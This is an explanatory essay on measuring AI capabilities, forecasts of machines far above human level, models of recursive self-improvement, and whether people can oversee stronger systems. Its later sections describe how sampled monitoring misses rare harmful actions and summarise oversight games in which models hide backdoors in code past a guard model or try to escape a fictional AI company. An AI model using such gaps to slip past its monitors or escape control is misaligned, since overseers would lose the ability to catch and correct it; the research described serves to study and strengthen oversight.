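The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The results show rapid progress from one model to the next, but they don't measure how the models compare with human attackers.

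### Tasks that take a week

METR published its latest measurements of task length in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide partly because METR had few tasks that long.

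An AI system has a horizon of one week if it succeeds in half of its attempts at tasks that take people a week. The human times come from people who succeeded, so the horizon doesn't show that the system is better than people at those tasks. The measure can show that one AI system handles tasks ten times as long as another, but it doesn't give a ratio between a system and a person.

Even a ratio between two systems needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for the systems as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

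The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time is more reliable, because it changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

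The biggest doubt is about how well these tasks represent ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. He found that, at an 80 per cent success rate, estimates from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the chart would have suggested about nine hours and six hours.

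OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original tasks. A likely reason is that METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, whereas a request from a colleague often depends on things nobody has written down. The gap is large enough to matter when judging which jobs AI can do unaided.

### Where people still lead

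METR's new tests include work that requires judgement. In one, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are few such tests, so they show that a gap exists but don't measure its size well.

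Choosing what to study seems harder for AI than working out how to study it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77 per cent.

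*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models read the research literature up to 2025 and propose what to do next, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches.

The last two tests treat human choices as the right answer. A model with a better idea than anyone in the field would lose marks for it, so neither test could show that a machine is better than people. The results are good evidence that models don't yet choose as researchers do, but weaker evidence that the models choose badly.

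People also still have the advantage of learning continuously, but models are getting better at building on what they have found within a single task. In *TasteVal*, 21 per cent of GPT-5's attempts were still improving after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43 per cent for the newer Fable 5.1.

In some settings, people no longer have a clear advantage in learning from few examples. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows only a few examples of its rule, and the best models now solve most of the puzzles. But people still learn a language or a profession from far less material than models need.

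Chatbots still get simple factual questions wrong. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven of them on practical questions about voting before the American elections of November 2026. In October, 14 per cent of the answers were wrong or out of date, and for Claude the share was one in three, NPR (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit got similar results on the public website. Voting rules differ between places and change often, so a model needs to look up the current ones, even if it can prove theorems.

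In physical work, machines do best where engineers can limit the surroundings or the task. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in 2025 that its cars had about 80 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a real advantage in a demanding skill, though the company made the comparison itself and its cars drive only in areas it has prepared for. Robots have no comparable record in jobs such as plumbing or home nursing, where the room and the problem are different at every visit.

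### One expert, a team or a field

The results differ in how many people the machine had to beat.

| Work | Who the machine had to beat | Multiple over people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing AI experiments | The best of two or more experts working separately | 2.3 for chip time, 32 for cost |
| Diagnosing very hard cases | Generalist doctors | 2.3 for correct answers, 3.8 for errors |
| Rewriting GitHub's software | An imagined team | About 3.5 to 7 for calendar time |
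| Week-long software tasks | Nobody; people only set the times | None |
| Taking over a test network | Nobody | None |
| Famous open problems | Everyone who had tried them | None |

Only the mathematical results concern a whole field. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to exceed people in virtually all fields. The Riemann proof is one success in one field, and an expert guided the search, though Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wondered whether it was the beginning of superintelligence.

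The public also sees mainly the successes. A company whose model solved ten of 1,000 open problems could announce the same ten proofs as a company whose model tried only those ten. Without a list of failed attempts, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a model's success rate is closer to 1 per cent or 100 per cent.

Open problems are also an unusual sample because people have already solved the problems they found easier. A machine that solves a few open problems has done something people could not, but it might still fail at problems a good graduate student would solve.

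Task selection can also make machines look worse. Evaluators can't compare models using a test that they all pass, so they look for tasks that the best models can't yet do, and new tests therefore tend to highlight weaknesses. Some of those weaknesses don't last long. A year ago METR's staff rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and Faisal reports that they now rate Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

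## When do forecasters expect machines far above human level, and why do they disagree?

Some tests of what AI models cannot do now go out of date within a year, but forecasters draw very different conclusions from this progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse saw a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than people within a decade. A year later, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel did not expect AI to outperform even good professionals in all non-physical work until about 2050.

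Forecasters have reached their dates in three main ways. Some estimate when computers will match the brain's capacity, some ask experts, and some model what happens when AI systems do AI research.

### Dates based on hardware

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom all estimated the brain's capacity and then worked out when computers would match it. In 1998 Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and used two estimates for the brain:

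lower estimate: 10^14 ÷ (1.5 × 10^12) ≈ 67, or about 6 doublings

higher estimate: 10^17 ÷ (1.5 × 10^12) ≈ 67,000, or about 16 doublings

If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, 6 doublings would take 6 to 9 years and 16 would take 16 to 24 years. Bostrom allowed slightly longer, giving 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate and 2015 to 2024 for the higher one. He trusted this rate of doubling for only about 15 years, so he had less confidence in the later dates.

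| Forecast of capacity | Forecast date | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: 10^14 in the best supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom: 10^17 in the best supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Moravec: 10^14 in a cheap computer | 2020s | About 2025, in a 2,000-dollar graphics card |
| Kurzweil: 10^16 for 1,000 dollars | About 2020 | Not yet |

Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, counts Kurzweil's forecast as a success because the supercomputer Fugaku could perform almost 5 × 10^17 operations per second by 2021. But Kurzweil's date was for a computer that an ordinary person could afford. A $700 graphics card from 2020 performed about 3 × 10^13 operations per second at standard precision, about 1/300 of the speed he forecast. Apart from this miss, the hardware forecasts were good.

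The forecasts of capability are harder to score because their dates have not passed. Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century, which ends in 2033, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI in the 2020s or 2030s. But Bostrom was wrong about the method. He expected researchers to copy how the brain learns, and he wrote that backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each weight in a network to reduce its errors, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train models with about a trillion parameters.

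The best supercomputer passed Bostrom's lower estimate in 2005, when no program could hold a sensible conversation. Unless that estimate was far too low, computing power alone was not enough to produce human-level ability. In 2020 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra tried to fix the method by estimating the computing needed to train a human-level system as well as to run one. Her median date for AI that would transform the economy was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

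The original method can no longer give a date, because Colossus 2 already exceeds even Carlsmith's cautious figure for the computing capacity needed to match one brain. Anyone who still expects human-level AI to take decades must believe that something other than computing capacity is missing.

### What AI researchers expect

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, including people who had attended conferences on AGI and 100 of the most-cited AI researchers. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2040 a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom also asked about superintelligence, which they defined as a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that it would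 arrive within two years of the human-level machine and a 75 per cent chance that it would arrive within thirty.

People who go to conferences on AGI probably expect it sooner than other researchers do. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues therefore surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They received 352 replies in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, with response rates between 15 and 21 per cent. They used a more demanding milestone, unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider whether this was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

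In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of such machines by about 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. A change of 13 years in a single year shows how uncertain the earlier forecasts were. ChatGPT had appeared between the last two surveys, and many respondents had presumably not expected anything like it so soon.

Grace and her colleagues also asked how likely it was that machines would become "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of the first milestone. The median answer was 50 per cent in 2016 and 60 per cent in 2022. The 2016 median for within two years was 10 per cent. No other large survey question comes closer to covering machines far above human level, but the question's definition of "vastly better" included machines that were vastly cheaper as well as those that were vastly more capable. A machine that did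 everything as well as people at a thousandth of the cost would therefore qualify.

The wording of the first milestone mattered even more. In 2023, Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents when machines could fully automate every occupation, instead of every task. The combined forecast was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. Respondents asked about occupations may have thought of particular jobs, such as surgery, that seemed hard to automate.

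Respondents also gave later dates when they estimated the probability for a given year than when they estimated the year for a given probability. Grace and her colleagues combined the two sets of answers, so their headline date of 2047 is a compromise between answers to slightly different questions.

AI researchers don't have a strong record of forecasting AI. In 2016, their median forecast was that machines would take more than 40 years to routinely come up with and prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. This year's proofs don't fully meet that description, since people chose the problems, but they suggest that the forecast was decades too late. The same respondents may not have been too pessimistic about physical work. They expected AI to drive trucks by 2027, and few driverless trucks are on the roads.

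### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, started a panel in June 2025 that includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of these superforecasters had finished in the top 2 per cent of an American government forecasting tournament in at least one year. They stayed accurate over several years, but the tournament was about geopolitics, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasting technology decades ahead.

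The panel's AGI forecasts come from a survey in April and May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system had to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It also had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

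The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80 per cent. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it would come before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it would come after 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

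People often quote 2050 as if it were the date by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not. But it applies only if the panel agrees at some point this century. Combining the two medians gives

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. To reach 50 per cent overall, the conditional probability has to be 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or about 63 per cent, which falls somewhere in the late 2050s. This is only an approximation, because the two medians may come from different people.

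The question is also about the panel's opinion, and people might keep disagreeing about whether a system meets the definition long after it does. Readers in a discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that the first report had misdescribed a question of this type, and the institute revised the report.

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts can already be tested. In April, the best AI system could complete software tasks that take people 1.5 hours, with 80 per cent success. The median expert predicted that the task length would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

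The median expert also predicted that AI would complete eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. Naam's comparison suggests that OpenAI's models passed eight hours on METR's chart later in 2026, years ahead of the experts' forecast. But the same models managed only tasks lasting minutes on work from OpenAI's staff, so reaching this milestone early is weak evidence that AGI will also arrive early.

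The panel also forecast AI's impact on society, which is closer to a measure of power than of capability. On a ten-point scale of technologies, the average expert gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity, 24 per cent that it would rank with agriculture, and 11 per cent that it would rank with the rise of humans. The superforecasters gave almost the same answers. They had expected less impact nine months earlier, and their forecasts had changed about twice as much as the experts' had.

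### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference between Anthropic's employees and other Americans. In August 2026, 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. More than half of those staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work by then.

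According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, a polling company questioned 10,980 adults who had signed up for online surveys and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees and did not weight their answers. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and the analysis excluded the 12 to 21 per cent who did so on each question. Employees were not given that option but could skip questions.

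When the polling company repeated the survey in September, the public's figure for a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39 to 44 per cent. Both surveys came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which may have changed more minds.

A Nobel-level discovery also requires less than superintelligence. A system could make one in chemistry and still be worse than people at most other things. So the 91 per cent does not show that Anthropic's staff expect machines far above human level by 2030, though many of them may.

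| Who answered | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and philosophers, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 50% by 2040 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens this century |
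| US adults, August 2026 | A Nobel-level discovery | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | A Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |

### A model of recursive improvement

Surveys leave open how people arrive at their dates. A mathematical model at least makes its assumptions visible. In the simplest model of recursive improvement, the rate at which an AI system's capability, A, increases depends on how capable it already is:

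dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the increase in A per year. The constant k sets the speed, and r determines how strongly present capability affects further progress. If r is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. If r is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed, and capability in the model becomes infinite at a definite date.

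Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. The solutions are

r = 0.5: A = (1 + t/4)²

r = 1: A = e^(t/2)

r = 1.5: A = 1 / (1 − t/4)²

where t is the number of years.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | Unbounded |

After one year, the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart because measurements of capability are so rough. After four years, one system is four times as capable as at the start and another has passed the top of the scale. People who agree about progress so far can therefore disagree completely about what comes next.

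Hardly anyone who uses such a model expects a machine to become infinitely capable. Ord explains that they expect the formula to stop working before the critical date. If the limits are far enough away, the formula could still hold while capability grows a thousandfold.

### Why the length of each cycle matters

Ord mainly objects that this model treats improvement as continuous. In reality, an AI system takes time to help build its successor, and only then can the successor start work on the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. In August 2026 he proved that capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if infinitely many cycles fit into that time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero.

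An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how this could happen. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But suppose no cycle can take less than three months, because engineers have to build and test each new chip. The first four doublings then take 45 months, and each later one takes three more. After four years the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and after five years they are 512 times as fast. Once the cycles stop getting shorter, growth is still extremely rapid but only exponential.

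The generation time also has to shrink quickly enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. If successive cycles take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit. If they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total stays below 1.65 years, and capability could become unbounded within that time even if each cycle added only the same fixed amount.

Growth can still outpace any exponential when every cycle takes just as long as the last. Suppose that each cycle takes one year and adds the square of the present capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to

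2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

after five years. It doubles in the first year and becomes 1,807 times as large in the fifth, though it is finite on every date. Ord concludes that growth like this, faster than exponential but never infinite, is much more likely than earlier models suggested.

This result is not very reassuring, because knowing that the increase was finite would do little to help a society that had to respond to a 1,807-fold increase in one year. It does give forecasters something to measure, which is how long each kind of improvement takes. Changes to the software around a model take seconds to test, while training a new model takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. Ord expects the quick improvements to run out unless the slow ones also continue.

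He considers it quite plausible that progress will be exponential while people do the research, then speed up as AI takes over and shortens the cycles. Once the cycles cannot get shorter, progress would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off near some limit. That limit might be far below the best possible intelligence, for example if the systems cannot get the right training data.

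### How quickly research gets harder

The case against explosive growth is that new ideas become harder to find, as Thorstad argued from drug and semiconductor research. The economist Charles Jones put this into a growth model in 1995, and Ord shows how recent writers have adapted it to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In this version A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, L rises in proportion to A, and the equation reduces to the simple model with

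r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is therefore faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. A team that included Nicholas Bloom and Jones estimated in 2020 that β was about 0.2 for semiconductors and 3.1 for the American economy as a whole, assuming that λ was 1. These give very different values:

semiconductors: r = 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8

whole economy: r = 1 + 1 − 3.1 = −1.1

With k at 0.5, A grows without limit within two and a half years under the first value of β, but takes four years to reach about 2.2 under the second. Software for AI may resemble semiconductors more than it resembles the whole economy, but nobody has measured β for research that AI systems do themselves.

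The supply of chips is another constraint. AI systems doing research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think, and a million of them could end up waiting for the same machines. Genewein and colleagues call sustained explosive growth a strong assumption. They expect obstacles to produce an S-shaped curve at some point, but they don't know when those obstacles will start to matter.

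Ord also points out that this model is about efficiency, so it describes explosive growth in the amount of AI labour, not in how capable each system is. Forecasts based on it therefore provide little direct evidence about machines far above human level, though such a large AI workforce would probably try to build them.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measures that would let the public follow progress inside AI companies, along with measures of how AI agents are overseen and how computing power is used.

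*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was on a scale that Epoch AI had proposed. AI leads a task if it does most of the work from general instructions and people only supervise. AI collaborated on most of the remaining work, but did none of the work with full autonomy.

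Claude's share of the work has risen rapidly, but that share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The actual gain could be higher, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or lower, because it doesn't do its own share instantly. The ratings could also be wrong in either direction, since they come from the company's own model.

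Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from earlier in the year, gives other evidence. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added in May. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

The same report describes a project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's unaided result and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about 18,000 dollars. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

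Anthropic also asked models what to do next at 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A copy of Claude that knew how each session ended preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for a model from November 2025, and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. This shows that models have improved at choosing the next step, but not that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

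Evidence from outside the companies is mixed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capability had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration began roughly two years before Claude led even 1 per cent of Anthropic's research, so recursive improvement is unlikely to be the main cause. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason at length before answering. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own work, and its *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

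### Definitions, evidence and models

Some of the disagreement about dates comes from differing definitions. A person could agree with forecasters who appear to contradict one another by expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery in 2028, outperform most professionals at desk work in 2040 and be better at every job in 2080. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, uses another milestone, forecasting when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). A company could reach that point long before it had a superintelligence.

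A second kind of disagreement is about evidence, and new results can settle it. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the project's forecasters, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. These reversals show that any one of the dates could easily change, though they are not a sign of bad forecasting if the evidence changed direction.

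Other disagreements are about models and persist even when people accept the same evidence. For example, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall AI progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a gain of about 40-fold, but argues that a fivefold gain would be enough if it meant that researchers worked five times faster. The post puts the required gain in the AI Futures Project's model at about eightfold.

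Suppose that progress rises as a fixed power of research labour. The three figures then imply different results from staff who are four times as productive:

| Gain needed to double the speed of progress | Speed of progress with a fourfold gain |
|---|---|
| 40-fold (Anthropic) | 1.3 times |
| 8-fold (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 times |
| 5-fold (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times |

The dispute is about how much progress depends on labour and how much on computing power, so another poll of Anthropic's staff would not resolve it. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study intended to find such disagreements. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what they would expect if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results. Asking this way separates what people think will happen from what they think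 it would mean.

Anthropic's survey suggests that its staff and the public differ mainly in what they expect AI to do. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, by about the same amount in both groups. Sacher and colleagues also found that 59 per cent of the staff, but only 26 per cent of Americans who use AI at work, said it cut the time for a task by at least three-quarters. The staff have better tools and do work that suits AI, so both groups may be describing their own experience correctly.

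### Who gains from a forecast

Anthropic's employees know the technology well, but they have reasons to overestimate it. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, and many of them own shares whose value depends on its success. Investors may pay more for a company if they believe its products will soon do most intellectual work.

But a company may also have a commercial reason to play down how fast its systems are improving, such as wanting to avoid regulation. Anthropic gave the most cautious of the three estimates of the effect of a fourfold gain in productivity, while Redwood Research, which studies the risks of AI, drew a more dramatic conclusion.

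Organisations that work on those risks attract more attention and funding if people think the danger is near. Academics who have criticised AI for decades may be slow to give up a position they are known for. Superforecasters have less at stake in the answer, but they built their reputations on questions where the world usually changed slowly, and they might wrongly expect the same here.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever year the forecaster was writing in. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. The study found no good evidence for the suspicion that forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes.

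This is a reason to give more weight to claims that outsiders can test, such as results on a public benchmark, than to an employee's sense of how fast AI is progressing. It does not show that any particular forecast is wrong.

### What would change forecasters' minds

The share of code that AI writes is a poor test of which side is right, because both expect it to keep rising. A rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, is better evidence but still ambiguous. Ord points out that this measure could go to infinity if a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task it covers. Such a system might still be unable to learn continuously or have original ideas.

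The time between generations of AI systems would be more informative. Explosive growth would look less likely if developers handed most of their research to AI and new generations still took as long to produce, and more likely if the cycles kept getting shorter without the improvements getting smaller. Even monthly growth that rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent would not prove that capability was going to become infinite, because it can follow that pattern forever and still be finite on every date.

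Another good test would be how well models do work that no computer can check. If they met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, or began to choose research questions that experts later judged better than the experts' own, one of the main reasons for expecting a long delay would disappear. If models kept proving theorems for several years but still failed at such work, forecasts of AGI within a few years would look much weaker.

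The clearest test of recursive improvement may come when spending on chips stops growing so fast, probably within about five years. More computing and better research both contribute to progress now, so it is hard to tell how much AI systems doing research are adding. If capability kept improving at the same rate after growth in computing slowed, the extra progress would have to come from better methods or data, and AI systems would be the most likely source. If progress slowed as well, recursive improvement would be weaker than its supporters think.

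## Can people oversee a system far more capable than themselves?

People can often check work they could not have done themselves. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people several minutes, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. If all work were this easy to check, people could supervise a system far more capable than themselves.

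But some claims are almost as hard to check as to discover. A driver can easily confirm that a delivery route is shorter than 500 kilometres, but confirming that no shorter route exists may take as much work as finding the route did. Similarly, it is much harder to confirm that a program has no flaws than to confirm a flaw someone has pointed out. Overseers of a powerful AI system often face the harder task, because they need to know that nothing is wrong.

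### Proofs that a machine can check

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best example so far of people trusting work they cannot follow. A person working full time at ten seconds a line would need about 24 years to read its 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody has to, because Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step. A mathematician needs to read only the statement of the theorem, which takes a few lines, and the definitions behind it. The kernel could contain a bug, but experts can inspect it and compare its results with those of independently written checkers.

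Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0 by convention. If someone writes a statement without accounting for this convention, it can be true in Lean but false in the sense they intended. A correct statement can also be narrower than a headline suggests. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result applies to a fluid with an outside force acting on it and does not settle the question for a fluid without one.

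Many results also have no formal version. Li and colleagues describe 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, many but not all of which have Lean proofs. A day later OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error.

Programmers can use similar methods to prove that software meets a formal specification. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, language models are making this feasible on a much larger scale. But the specification has to include everything that matters. For example, a proof that a payment program never loses money does not show that it keeps customers' data private.

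Most decisions, such as whether a city should build a hospital, have no formal specification at all.

### More than anyone can read

Even if every piece of work were easy to check, there could be too much of it. Suppose that 1,000 AI agents write continuously at a chatbot's usual 2,200 words a minute, and that a person reads 240 words a minute for eight hours a day:

one agent: 2,200 × 1,440 minutes ≈ 3.2 million words a day

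1,000 agents: 3.2 billion words a day

one reader: 240 × 480 minutes ≈ 115,000 words a day

3.2 billion ÷ 115,000 ≈ 28,000 working days

At 250 working days a year, the reader would need about 110 years to read one day's output. Real agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to run, but even if they wrote for only a tenth of the day, reading their output would take 11 years.

Oversight is already a problem on a smaller scale. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for each workday of its human staff. If a workday is eight hours and the agents spend a tenth of it writing, each person would need almost three days to read one day's output.

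Overseers can instead read a random sample of an agent's actions, which is a good way to find common mistakes but not rare disasters. If 1 per cent of the actions are harmful, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If one in a million is harmful, overseers need a sample of about three million for the same chance.

Speed is a separate problem because an agent may finish an action before anyone has read about it. Its operator can make it wait for approval, but then it works only as fast as the person approving its actions.

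Overseers can handle a large volume of output by adding readers or automatic checkers, and they can handle a fast system by making it wait for review. Neither measure helps if they would not recognise a harmful action after reading about it.

### Oversight as a game

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how its success depends on the difference in ability between the supervisor and the system it supervises. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. They had many language models play both roles, then used the results to give each model a separate Elo score for each role.

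They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In their theory, a model needs some minimum general ability to play a game at all. Above that minimum, its skill rises in a straight line with its general ability until it can't play any better, as with perfect play in noughts and crosses.

The four games were very different:

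- **Mafia:** five villagers discuss who among them is secretly eliminating players, then vote someone out.
- **Debate:** a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers to a question and picks one.
- **Backdoor Code:** a model hides a flaw in a program that still passes its ordinary tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- **Wargames:** one model tries to escape from a fictional AI company, another tries to stop it, and a third narrates what happens.

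The table gives estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than the Guard's. With a gap that large, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91 per cent of the time.

| Game | Role that benefits more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
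| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

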